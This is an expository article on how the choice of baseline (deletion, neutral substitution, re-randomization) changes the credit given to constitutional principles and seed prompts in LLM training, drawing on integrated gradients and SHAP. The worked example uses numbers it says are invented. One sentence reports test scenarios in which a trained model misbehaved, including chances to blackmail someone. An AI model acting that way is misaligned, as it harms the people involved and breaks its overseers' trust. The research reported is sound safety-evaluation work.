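# How the choice of baseline changes the credit given to constitutional principles and seed prompts

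## Principles, seed prompts and three meanings of absence

Developers often train large language models on text generated by other language models. People still supply the starting material, commonly constitutions and seed prompts. A constitution is a document of principles for generating or judging training data. Each principle is one rule or value statement, such as an instruction to prefer the less harmful of two answers. Seed prompts are human-written prompts or examples from which a model generates more prompts. The pipeline is the chain of steps from these human inputs, through the generated data, to the trained model.

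A developer may want to know how much of the finished model's behavior comes from the constitution and how much from the seed prompts. To find out, the developer compares the model with one produced when one of these inputs is absent. Absence can mean that the developer deletes the input, replaces it with something neutral, or draws a new one at random. These choices can lead to different conclusions about which input was responsible.

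### How a few human inputs become a training set

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described the method that brought the word "constitution" into this field. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, started with requests meant to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them, and a pretrained model, given a few examples in its prompt, generated another 140,335, about three quarters of the total. A model trained only to be helpful answered each request, often harmfully. The team then had this model criticize its own answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and rewrite the answer to fix the fault. After four such rounds per request, the team trained a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

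In the second stage, the newly trained model produced two answers to each request, and another model chose the one that better fit a randomly drawn principle. The team used these choices to train a preference model, which assigns a score to any answer, and then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant toward high-scoring answers. The team therefore used the constitution twice, first to rewrite answers and then to choose between them.

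Seed prompts act earlier, by shaping the questions. The human input in *SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) was 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote by hand. At each step, the program showed the language model GPT-3 six instructions from this set and two that the model had generated earlier, and GPT-3 wrote new ones. A filter kept a new instruction only if its wording did not overlap too much with any already in the pool. The process ended with 52,445 instructions, about 300 for every human-written seed. GPT-3 also generated the example inputs and answers, and the researchers then trained it on the resulting data.

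In newer pipelines, models do even more of the work. According to Anthropic's January 2026 announcement *Claude's new constitution*, Claude models use the constitution to produce documents about it, conversations where it might be relevant, responses in line with it and rankings of possible responses. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such procedure in six steps. The researchers divided the constitution into sections and generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem. Claude drafted the user's prompt, revised it and wrote a first response under an instruction to follow the constitution's values. It then rewrote that response with the relevant section in view.

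In all these pipelines, the model that writes or judges the data also contributes its own interpretations and default behavior. It has to interpret a principle before the principle can affect an answer. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a model could read "minimize harm" as covering only physical injury, or emotional and reputational injury too, and could switch between the readings unpredictably. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the model fills in the meaning of a phrase as general as "good for humanity" from its own training data. A model's default behavior is what it does, as assistant or judge, when no written principle tells it what to do. If the default already favors refusing dangerous requests, a principle that demands refusal may add little.

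### Why credit matters

Claims that human choices anchor a model's values depend on how much those choices change its behavior. Bai and colleagues wrote that in their method "the only human oversight is provided through a list of rules or principles". This refers to harmlessness; for helpfulness they still used 135,296 human comparisons. Even for harmlessness, people wrote tens of thousands of the requests to which the model applied the principles. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) state in *Claude's Constitution* that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior", but grant that training is difficult and that the behavior might not always match the document.

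Proposals for public control of AI build on the same connection. *Living constitutions* (2026) treats the written document, rather than the training pipeline, as the object of governance, because people can read, cite and dispute a document. These are good reasons to prefer a document to private training labels, but they do not establish how much the document affects the model's behavior. If the seed prompts or the model's defaults account for most of a behavior, citizens who rewrite the principles will change that behavior less than they expect.

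### Credit as a difference

Let v be a measured behavior of the trained model, such as the share of harmful requests that it refuses. The credit of an input is then

credit = v(actual pipeline) − v(same pipeline with the input absent).

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and a second model, from a pipeline without the constitution, refuses 60%. The constitution's credit is 30 percentage points. Credit is negative when the behavior is more common without the input. Two training runs on the same inputs rarely give identical models, so a careful comparison averages results over several runs with the input and several without it.

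The definition follows the usual statistical treatment of cause and effect, where the effect of an intervention is the outcome with it minus the outcome without it. Ordinarily only one of the two outcomes occurs. A developer can observe both by paying to train a second model without the intervention, but must first decide exactly what to remove.

Wang and colleagues raised GPT-3's score on a set of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a scale that measures overlap with reference answers. Their baseline was GPT-3 without any of the extra training, so the 33.1-point gain reflects the entire procedure and does not show how much the 175 seed prompts contributed.

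Kutasov and colleagues removed only the last of their six steps, in which Claude rewrites its response to fit the constitution. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of test scenarios, such as those that offer it a chance to blackmail someone. They attribute a 19-fold reduction in misbehavior to the step. The previous step still included the instruction to follow the constitution's values, so the comparison measures the effect of the final rewrite, not of the constitution as a whole.

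### Three baselines

A baseline is the state of an input that a researcher treats as its absence. The table gives an example of each kind of baseline for a constitution with one principle, "prefer the less harmful answer", and for a seed set of requests meant to provoke harmful answers.

| Baseline | For the principle | For the seed set |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Ask the judge which answer is better, and give no principle. | Ask the generator for new requests, and show it no examples. |
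| Neutral substitution | Give a principle of the same length about clear formatting. | Show the same number of everyday requests of similar length. |
| Re-randomization | Draw principles from a pool by many drafters, train a model with each and average the results. | Draw new sets of provocative requests from a large human-written pool, train a model with each and average. |

Deletion removes the input without replacing it. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to whole stages of training. Without retraining the model, they estimate how it would behave if the updates from one stage, such as fine-tuning, had not occurred but all the others had.

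When a constitutional principle is deleted, the judge still has to prefer one answer, and it does so by its default behavior. Deletion therefore compares the written principle with that default. Bai and colleagues gave a related reason for choosing the word "constitution", which is that a developer cannot avoid choosing some principles to govern an AI system, "even if they remain hidden or implicit". For seed prompts, the meaning of deletion depends on the pipeline. A generator that receives no examples may still produce requests from a general instruction. Without such an instruction, the pipeline may produce no training set at all, and the comparison then gives the seeds credit for everything that the training achieved.

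Neutral substitution replaces the input with one of similar form that lacks the content under test. This keeps the prompt length and the number of training examples roughly constant, so the difference in v reflects the content of the principle or seeds rather than the mere presence of text. However, the substitute may not be neutral. For example, a substitute principle about formatting might lead a judge to favor longer answers, which might be more or less harmful. Any effect the substitute has on the behavior is subtracted from the credit.

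Re-randomization draws the input again from a stated distribution D and averages the results. Write A for the actual constitution, S for the actual seed prompts and v(A, S) for the behavior of the model that they produce. Then

credit of A = v(A, S) − E[v(A′, S)], where A′ is a random draw from D

and E denotes the average over such draws. In practice a researcher draws a handful of constitutions, trains a model with each and takes the mean. The result compares this constitution with a typical member of D. If D contains only documents that forbid the same things in different words, the credit will be near zero, even when every one of them changes the model a great deal. A credit figure of this kind means little unless the researcher also states D.

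*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) offers a close parallel from reinforcement learning, where the task is to decide which of an agent's actions led to a reward. It lets the researcher replace an action with random behavior, with the choice of a fixed reference policy (a rule for choosing actions), or with a fresh draw from the agent's own policy. The first option measures how much the action contributed relative to acting at random, the second measures improvement over the reference policy, and the third shows whether that specific action mattered compared with what the same agent typically does.

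### Dividing credit between two inputs

The simplest way to give credit to several inputs is to remove each in turn while the rest stay in place. This is the leave-one-out difference:

leave-one-out credit of A = v(A, S) − v(S),

where v(S) is the behavior when the seed prompts are present and the constitution is absent. It goes wrong when inputs overlap. *Absolute Shapley Value* (2020) gives the case of a data set that contains an exact copy of one example. Removing either copy changes nothing, because the other remains, so both receive zero credit however useful their content is. Near-copies cause the same trouble in a milder form, and Bai and colleagues described many of their own 16 principles as quite similar.

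The opposite difficulty is joint necessity, where neither input works alone. A bank's safe-deposit box often has two locks, one for the customer's key and one for the bank's. Let v be 1 if the box opens and 0 if it stays shut, so that v is 1 only when both keys are used. Leave-one-out gives each key a credit of 1, so the credits add up to 2 even though v is only 1. Constitutional principles and seed prompts can depend on each other in the same way. A principle about refusing to help with hacking has nothing to apply to if no training prompt mentions hacking, and prompts about hacking may teach the model little about refusal if no principle favors it.

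The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, avoids the double counting. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much v changes when each arrives, and averages over all possible orders. With two inputs there are only two orders, and

credit of A = ½[(v(A) − v(none)) + (v(A, S) − v(S))].

The first difference is what the constitution contributes when it is added first, and the second is what it contributes when the seed prompts are already there. The formula for S is the same with A and S swapped, and the two credits always add up to v(A, S) − v(none). In the safe-deposit box example, the credit for each key is ½[(0 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = ½.

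In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) used the Shapley value to divide a model's performance among its sources of training data. They argued that the division should meet three conditions, which only the Shapley formula satisfies, up to a constant factor. A source that never changes the result should receive nothing, and two sources that always contribute equally should receive the same credit. When the performance measure is a sum of separate scores, a source's credit should be the sum of its credits for each score. They also stressed that a source's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the other data.

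Compute limits how many inputs the method can handle, because it requires a pipeline for each combination of present and absent inputs. Two inputs require four pipelines, but crediting each of 16 principles separately would require 65,536. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sampled random orders instead of computing every combination.

Every credit figure, whether a leave-one-out difference or a Shapley value, depends on the choice of baseline, and averaging over orders does not remove this dependence. The terms v(A), v(S) and v(none) each describe a pipeline with at least one absent input, and a researcher has to choose what replaces it before training the model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which divide a single prediction among a model's input features, are well known to depend on a baseline in the same way.

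## How integrated gradients and SHAP depend on the baseline

Integrated gradients and SHAP are feature attribution methods. A feature is one of a model's input values, such as the brightness of a pixel or the income of a loan applicant.

Most models cannot run with a feature left out. An image classifier needs a number for every pixel, so someone must choose a number to represent a missing pixel. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argued that attribution needs a baseline because people assign blame by comparing outcomes with and without a cause. They represented absence with a single baseline input on which the model's prediction is neutral. They regarded a black image as the natural choice for object recognition, and for text they suggested an embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word) of all zeros.

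### The integrated gradients formula

Let f be the model's output, such as the probability it assigns to "goldfinch". Let x be the actual input and x′ the baseline. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

The first factor is the difference between the feature's actual value and its baseline value. As α runs from 0 to 1 in the integral, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, the picture brightens from black to the original. The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output changes when feature i alone changes slightly, and the integral averages this rate over the path. In practice, a program averages over a finite number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 calls to the network.

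The path matters because a model's output often levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues gave the example of a function with one feature that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so a method that uses only the derivative at the input gives the feature no credit. With a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the difference of 2 between input and baseline gives an attribution of 1, the entire change in the output.

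Integrated gradients always account for the entire change in this way, a property known as completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′).

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Each attribution is the part of the change in f between the baseline and the input that comes from movement in one feature, and these parts add up to the total change. This is true for any baseline, so completeness is not a reason to choose one baseline over another.

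For example, suppose a function f multiplies two features, x₁ and x₂, and the input is (2, 3), so the output is 6.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Sundararajan and colleagues advised developers to check that the output at the baseline is near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself. All three baselines pass this check and satisfy completeness, but either feature can receive all of the credit or none of it, depending on the baseline.

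### Features that match the baseline

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) makes a feature's attribution zero whenever its value equals its baseline value, whatever the model does with that feature. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) illustrates this with a model that predicts health risks and has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the baseline is 0, a common default, and a patient's blood sugar is also 0, then blood sugar gets an attribution of 0, even though that level would be fatal.

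The same thing happens with images. When Sturmfels and colleagues applied integrated gradients with a black baseline to a photograph of a killer whale, the black parts of the animal received no credit for the classifier's correct answer. Any other constant color causes the same problem for pixels of that color. A baseline is meant to represent missing features, which should get no credit, but black can represent a missing feature in one picture and be a property of the animal in another.

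Giving no credit to features that match the baseline is sometimes useful. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) considered an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only features the applicant can change.

A constitutional principle that matches the judge's default behavior also gets little credit under deletion, but for a slightly different reason. Integrated gradients gives zero credit to a feature that equals its baseline value because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two. In a pipeline, the credit is low because the measured effect of deleting the principle is small, which can happen even when the default and the principle have nothing in common except the behavior they produce.

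### Other ways to represent a missing pixel

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives to a constant color. Each one avoids some fault of another and has a fault of its own.

| Baseline | What takes the place of the image | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | One color everywhere, such as black | Pixels of that color get no credit |
| Maximum distance | For each pixel, the permitted value farthest from the actual one | It contains a lot of information about the original image |
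| Blurred | A blurred copy of the image | Pixels that resemble their neighbors tend to get less credit |
| Uniform | Random values from the whole permitted range | Some pixels match the baseline by chance and get little credit |
| Gaussian | The image plus random noise | Chance matches occur here too, and the user must choose the amount of noise |

Averaging over many random baselines reduces the effect of chance matches. The baseline is then effectively a distribution D, as in re-randomization. Sturmfels and colleagues also tried drawing baselines from the training images, which avoids assuming that neighboring pixels are independent. They acknowledged that averaging means choosing D instead of a single baseline x′, and asked whether this merely postpones the problem.

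To compare the baselines, they computed attributions for 1,000 correctly classified images, replaced the pixels with the most credit, and recorded how far the classifier's output for the correct answer fell. A larger fall suggests that the attribution credited the pixels that mattered. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. In a second test, which replaced a whole box of pixels around the center of the credited area, all the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than random noise.

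These tests cannot identify the best baseline, because they also need a baseline to replace the pixels they remove. Sturmfels and colleagues used either an average value or a blurred version, and the blurred baseline did especially well when the test also used blurring. They wondered whether uniform noise would have done better in a test that replaced pixels with uniform noise, and they reached no conclusion about which baseline is best.

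Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied this difficulty on a larger scale, scoring 14,000 explanations of decisions by ResNet50, a standard image classifier, with 11 baselines. In the deletion test, which replaces pixels in order of their credit, the ranking of attribution methods depended heavily on the baseline. A researcher could often make a particular method rank higher by picking a baseline that favored it.

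They also proved that the problem arises even in a linear model, which outputs a weighted sum of the pixels. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by its weight times its brightness. Integrated gradients ranks pixels by this product, and is among the methods that achieve the best possible score. Adding random noise to a pixel instead changes the output by the weight times the noise, so brightness no longer matters and the best methods rank pixels by weight alone. A pixel with weight 1 and brightness 0.9 is more important than one with weight 3 and brightness 0.1 if removing a pixel means setting it to zero (0.9 against 0.3), but less important if it means adding noise.

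The opposite procedure, the insertion test, starts from a baseline image and adds the most important pixels first. Its rankings were much more stable. But about 80% of the score came from images unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the stability may be due more to how the classifier handles such images than to the attributions.

Picard and colleagues wanted a baseline that removes information without producing such strange images. None of the existing baselines did both well. Most were not neutral, because the classifier confidently named an object when shown only the baseline. Filling the gap with a realistic, computer-generated background could leave the information in place. If a classifier recognizes a husky by the snow behind it, a generator asked to replace the snow may well supply more snow. The team then constructed an image that produces zero activity in the layer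 just before the classifier's output. This was a better compromise, but the image was different for each model. If the same holds for language models, a principle that looks neutral to a researcher may not be neutral for the model that judges the answers.

### How SHAP fills in absent features

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. It gives each of a model's features its Shapley value.

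Because the model cannot run on a partial input, SHAP uses a background, which is a set of example inputs. Suppose that a credit model uses income, age and savings, and that only income is present. The program keeps the applicant's actual income and copies age and savings from a row of the background. It does this for every row, runs the model on each of these mixed inputs and averages the outputs. In symbols,

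v(S) = average over background rows b of f(x_S, b_rest),

where S is the set of present features, x_S contains their actual values and b_rest contains the background values of the others. A background with a single row amounts to neutral substitution, and one with many rows resembles re-randomization.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the effect of the background with a function that adds four numbers. At x = [1, 2, 3, 4] the output is 10. Adding feature i replaces its background value bᵢ with its actual value xᵢ, so the sum changes by xᵢ − bᵢ regardless of which other features are present. The Shapley value of feature i is therefore xᵢ minus the average of bᵢ over the background.

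| Background | x₁ = 1 | x₂ = 2 | x₃ = 3 | x₄ = 4 | Output with all features absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One row of zeros | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Uniform on 0 to 10, exact average | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 20 |
| 100 random rows from that range | −3.85 | −3.23 | −2.34 | −0.93 | 20.36 |

With a background of zeros, the fourth feature has the largest effect. With the uniform background it has the smallest, so ranking features by the absolute size of their attributions gives the reverse order. Ranking them by signed value gives the same order with both backgrounds, with the fourth feature highest. In every row, the attributions and the output with all features absent add up to 10, apart from rounding. Geada and colleagues accepted both answers as correct but found the uniform one less intuitive. They also pointed out that they could recognize zero as a good background only because they knew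 the function, which is rarely possible with a real model.

Similar backgrounds can give similar results. Geada and colleagues explained a model of Californian house prices with three backgrounds, which were a random sample of the training data, 100 cluster centers that summarize the data, and all 16,512 training rows. The three sets of attributions were very similar. A fourth background used constructed examples with predicted prices close to the lowest in the data. With that background, almost every attribution was positive, because nearly any feature of an ordinary house raises its price above that of the cheapest.

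In *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026) compared baselines that differ more fundamentally. They evaluated one of their functions, −2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃, at (1, 1, 1).

| Baseline | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ | Credit of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single point | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Independent random values around zero | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlated random values around zero | −0.39 | −0.03 | 0.41 |
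| Independent random values close to the actual input | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlated case gives different results because there the researchers averaged over the likely values of the absent features, given the present ones. When the features are strongly correlated, learning that x₁ is 1 suggests that x₂ is close to 1, so some of the effect of x₂ is credited to x₁. The last row shows the danger of drawing baselines too close to the actual input, and a pool of near-identical constitutions carries the same danger. Herren and colleagues concluded that the baseline is part of the definition of what SHAP estimates, so more data or computing power cannot settle which row is right.

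### Why the uniqueness theorem does not choose a baseline

Advocates of SHAP often cite the theorem that only the Shapley value meets conditions like those Ghorbani and Zou listed. Sundararajan and Najmi objected that the theorem applies only after someone has specified v(S) for every combination of present features. A trained model is a function f that needs a value for every feature, so the researcher has to construct v from f, and each construction has its own unique Shapley value.

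They compared three constructions. One takes the values of absent features from a single baseline, another averages over random baselines, and conditional expectation averages over the training examples that share the values of the present features. Conditional expectation can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. In one of their examples, the model's output is y² and does not depend on the other feature, x. In the data, y is almost always 1 or 2, but in rare cases x and y are both 5. In those cases, knowing that x is 5 is enough to tell that y is 5. The output is 25, which is 22.5 above average, and x gets half of this difference.

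Sundararajan and Najmi also found this with real data when they trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The model ignored seven of the features, but conditional expectation still gave them credit, while the single-baseline version gave them zero. They warned that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model relies on a characteristic it never uses.

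*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) nevertheless defended conditional expectation as the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. The two sides disagree about what an explanation should describe. Sundararajan and Najmi wanted the conditions to hold for the function the model computes. Conditional expectation measures how much information a feature carries about the prediction, and a feature the model doesn't use can carry some if it is correlated with one the model does use.

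A researcher who draws several baseline inputs at random must also choose whether to draw them together or independently. Sundararajan and Najmi considered two features that are each 0 or 1, with an output equal to their product. When both features are actually 1, they share the difference between the output of 1 and the average output over the baseline draws. If the draws are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, that average is 0.5 and the shared credit is 0.5. If the same values are drawn independently, the average is 0.25 and the shared credit is 0.75. Redrawing a pipeline's constitutions and seed prompts as matched pairs can therefore give different credit from redrawing them separately.

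Both methods still require the user to choose a baseline, even under stricter conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi proved that their single-baseline version is the only method that satisfies a longer list of conditions, but that list does not determine the baseline. For integrated gradients, other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides four new sets of conditions that no other baseline method satisfies.

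Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can assign credit differently even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two numbers, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one along the straight path from the baseline to the input, whereas the Shapley value gives each number half the credit.

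### How much SHAP explanations vary in practice

When the background is a random sample, drawing a new sample can change the explanation even if the model and the input stay the same. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this by explaining each input five times, each time with a new background of 100 rows. On a data set of 45,000 credit records, 42.9% of pairs of explanations for the same neural network prediction disagreed about the most important feature. Results were much more stable on two smaller data sets, where the most common top feature ranked first about 96% to 97% of the time.

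The attributions changed only slightly, but several features had similar attributions, so small changes reordered them. The random background may not explain all of the variation, because SHAP also samples combinations of features and the experiment did not fully control that sampling.

Using cluster centers as the background made the explanations more consistent from run to run, but they still did not match those from the full training data. For a decision tree on the same credit records, the top three features differed substantially from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with cluster centers, against 6% with random rows. A researcher who averages over only a few sampled constitutions may likewise get unstable results. Using a small set of representative constitutions may give stable results that differ from an average over the full set.

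*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such differences affect the people who use the explanations. It compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in how they define absence, using 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The version with a baseline of zeros ranked features differently from those that draw values from the data. The zero baseline did best on a deletion test, but participants tended to find its explanations confusing.

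None of the eight versions reliably made participants' decisions more accurate. Three, including the one that uses average values as the baseline, made participants noticeably more confident than they were with no explanation. Confidence in an explanation is therefore poor evidence that its baseline was a good choice.

### Three choices in any explanation by removal

Covert and colleagues showed that SHAP belongs to a much larger family. They identified 26 methods that explain a model by removing features, and described each one by three choices:

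- how to remove a feature, for example by substituting a default value or averaging over a distribution;
- which behavior of the model to measure, such as its prediction or its error;
- how to summarize the results, for example by removing one feature at a time or by computing Shapley values.

The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues recombined them to produce more than 60 new methods. Assigning credit to a constitution also requires choosing a baseline, a behavior v, and a way to summarize that behavior, either leave-one-out differences or Shapley values. Two studies that use the same baseline can therefore disagree about a constitution because they measured different behaviors or summarized them differently.

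Some of the 26 methods train a separate model for each set of features. These methods most resemble a pipeline experiment, and they can give very different results from methods that don't retrain the model. Sturmfels and colleagues described a data set with two highly correlated features and a model that uses only the first. Integrated gradients can correctly show that this model relies on the first feature. But if a researcher removes that feature and trains a new model, the new model can use the second feature and perform almost as well. Overlapping principles can replace each other in the same way.

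SHAP runs a finished model on mixtures of real and background values that may be unlike anything in its training data. In a pipeline experiment, the researcher trains a new model for each comparison on its own data, so the final model does not have this problem. The models that generate and judge that data still might, if the researcher gives them an empty or irrelevant list of principles.

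## A worked example: one pipeline, three baselines, three answers

A small calculation shows how much credit the choice of baseline can shift between a principle and a set of seed prompts. The numbers for this pipeline are invented, though each has a plausible cause.

A developer is training an assistant with a constitution of several principles and a seed set S of medical questions, such as whether two painkillers are safe to take together. A generator writes thousands of new prompts modeled on the seeds, another model drafts two answers to each prompt, and a judge uses the constitution to pick one. Under principle A, the judge should prefer the answer that better protects the user from harm, and the principle includes warnings as an example. The developer trains the assistant on the chosen answers and then asks it new medical questions. The behavior v is the percentage of its answers that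 contain a safety warning, such as a list of symptoms that call for a doctor.

| Baseline (invented results, %) | A and S both actual | A absent, S actual | A actual, S absent | Both absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 60 | 50 | 20 | 15 |
| Neutral substitution | 60 | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| Re-randomization | 60 | 57 | 55 | 53 |

### Deletion

When the developer deletes A and repeats the pipeline, v falls only to 50, because the judge prefers cautious answers to medical questions even without A. Deleting S instead lowers v to 20. The generator then has only a general instruction to write varied requests, and it mostly writes requests to edit emails or explain historical events, for which A rarely matters. With both deleted, v is 15, which mainly reflects what the model learned in pretraining.

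The Shapley value averages an input's effect when it arrives first and when it arrives second:

credit of A = ½[(20 − 15) + (60 − 50)] = 7.5

credit of S = ½[(50 − 15) + (60 − 20)] = 37.5

The seed prompts get five times as much credit as the principle. Part of the seeds' credit depends on the judge, because the seeds supply medical questions and the judge is cautious enough to favor answers with warnings even without the principle. With a less cautious judge, v might be 25 instead of 50 when A is absent, which would raise A's credit to 20 and lower S's to 25.

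Real models differ this much in their default caution. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted answers that explicitly said the model was not a medical professional, a narrower test than the one in the example. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash included this disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. By 2025 the average was 0.97%. A model may apply different standards when it judges answers than when it writes them, but these figures suggest that switching to a different judge could change A's credit under deletion without any edit to A.

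### Neutral substitution

The developer now replaces A with a principle of the same length favoring concise, clearly laid-out answers. With the medical seeds still in place, v drops to 25. The judge has an explicit instruction that applies to every pair of answers, which it follows instead of its cautious default. Warnings make an answer longer, so the judge tends to choose the answer without one.

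The developer replaces the medical seeds with the same number of everyday practical questions, about frying food, climbing ladders and using cleaning products. With A in place, the judge prefers answers that mention hot oil or toxic fumes. The assistant learns to give warnings in general, including on medical questions, so v is 45. When the formatting principle also replaces A, v is 20, a little lower than with the medical seeds and the same principle, because drafts about everyday tasks contain fewer warnings.

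credit of A = ½[(45 − 20) + (60 − 25)] = 30

credit of S = ½[(25 − 20) + (60 − 45)] = 10

The principle now gets three times as much credit as the seeds, although the actual pipeline and the finished assistant are the same as before.

A developer who has run both baselines can see what causes the reversal. Deleting A lowers v by 10 points, while replacing it lowers v by 35. The other 25 points come from the substitute, which pushes the judge away from warnings. The substitute seeds, which are everyday questions, have the opposite effect. With A in place, they raise v by 25 points, from 20 with no seeds to 45. Neither substitute is neutral for this behavior, and both errors favor A over S.

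Training data that looks harmless can change a model's safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models fine-tuned on general-purpose instructions with no safety-related questions. In every case, the models became substantially more willing to fulfill unsafe requests. The change was much smaller when one of the models was trained on its own answers to the same questions, so the effect came largely from the answers in the dataset. A substitute seed set could likewise change how cautious the assistant is through the answers it leads to, even if all its questions look harmless.

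### Re-randomization

For the last baseline, the developer asks many other people to write a harm-avoidance principle and trains an assistant with each one. The results average 57. Most drafts lead the judge to similar choices, and A does slightly better because it explicitly mentions warnings.

The developer also draws new seed sets from a large pool of patients' questions, and the average is 55. The set it originally used has more questions about symptoms and fewer about medicines than a typical draw. This could easily matter, because Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment but only 2.5% of answers about medication safety. When the developer redraws both inputs, the average is 53.

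credit of A = ½[(55 − 53) + (60 − 57)] = 2.5

credit of S = ½[(57 − 53) + (60 − 55)] = 4.5

Both credits are small because every draw is still a harm-avoidance principle or a set of medical questions. A would get more credit if the pool contained principles on all subjects, since most draws would then be unrelated to harm.

### The total to be shared

The next table sets the Shapley credits beside the leave-one-out differences.

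| Baseline | Leave-one-out, A | Leave-one-out, S | Shapley, A | Shapley, S | Total to be shared | A's percentage of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 10 | 40 | 7.5 | 37.5 | 45 | 17% |
| Neutral substitution | 35 | 15 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 75% |
| Re-randomization | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 | 36% |

The leave-one-out differences add up to more than the total under every baseline because the inputs reinforce each other. Under deletion, for example, A adds 10 points with the medical seeds and only 5 without them. The Shapley value splits this extra 5 points equally, so each input's credit is 2.5 points below its leave-one-out difference.

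The two measures can differ more when there are more inputs. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, showed that the leave-one-out difference has a weight of only 1/n in the Shapley average for n inputs. That weight is 1/2 with two inputs but 1/16 with 16 principles, and the other 15/16 falls on pipelines in which at least one other principle is also absent.

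Shapley credits always add up to the actual pipeline's result minus the result with both inputs absent. Integrated gradients have a similar property, called completeness. The actual pipeline's result is always 60, but the result with both inputs absent is 15, 20 or 53, depending on the baseline, so the credits add up to 45, 40 or 7.

For this reason, percentages of credit from different baselines are not comparable. A's credit is 7.5 points under deletion and 2.5 under re-randomization, yet its percentage roughly doubles, from 17% to 36%. A percentage also leaves out the part of the behavior that isn't being divided up. Under re-randomization, that part is 53 of the 60 points and includes most of what the developer gained by choosing medical questions and a harm-avoidance principle.

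The total also depends on how the developer defines an empty pipeline. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) divides credit among several sources of preference data, which records which of two answers is better. Its baseline, with no sources present, is the model before any preference training. In the invented pipeline, the model is still trained on generic prompts and the judge's default choices when both A and S are absent. If the untrained model gave warnings in 5% of its answers and the developer used that figure instead of 15%, the total under deletion would grow from 45 to 55 points. Each input would gain 5 points of Shapley credit, but the leave-one-out differences would stay the same.

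Differential privacy has a similar problem. It limits how much a trained model can reveal about any single record in its training data. The strength of the guarantee is a number, ε, defined by comparing data sets that differ in one record. That record can be removed, blanked out or replaced with another. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), the guarantee for replacement is about twice as strong as the other two at the same ε, so values of ε are comparable only when they use the same definition.

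Most software uses the definition in which the record is missing. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and Jälkö, 2025) showed that this definition overstates how well training protects a record's contents, rather than its presence in the data.

### What fills the gap after a deletion

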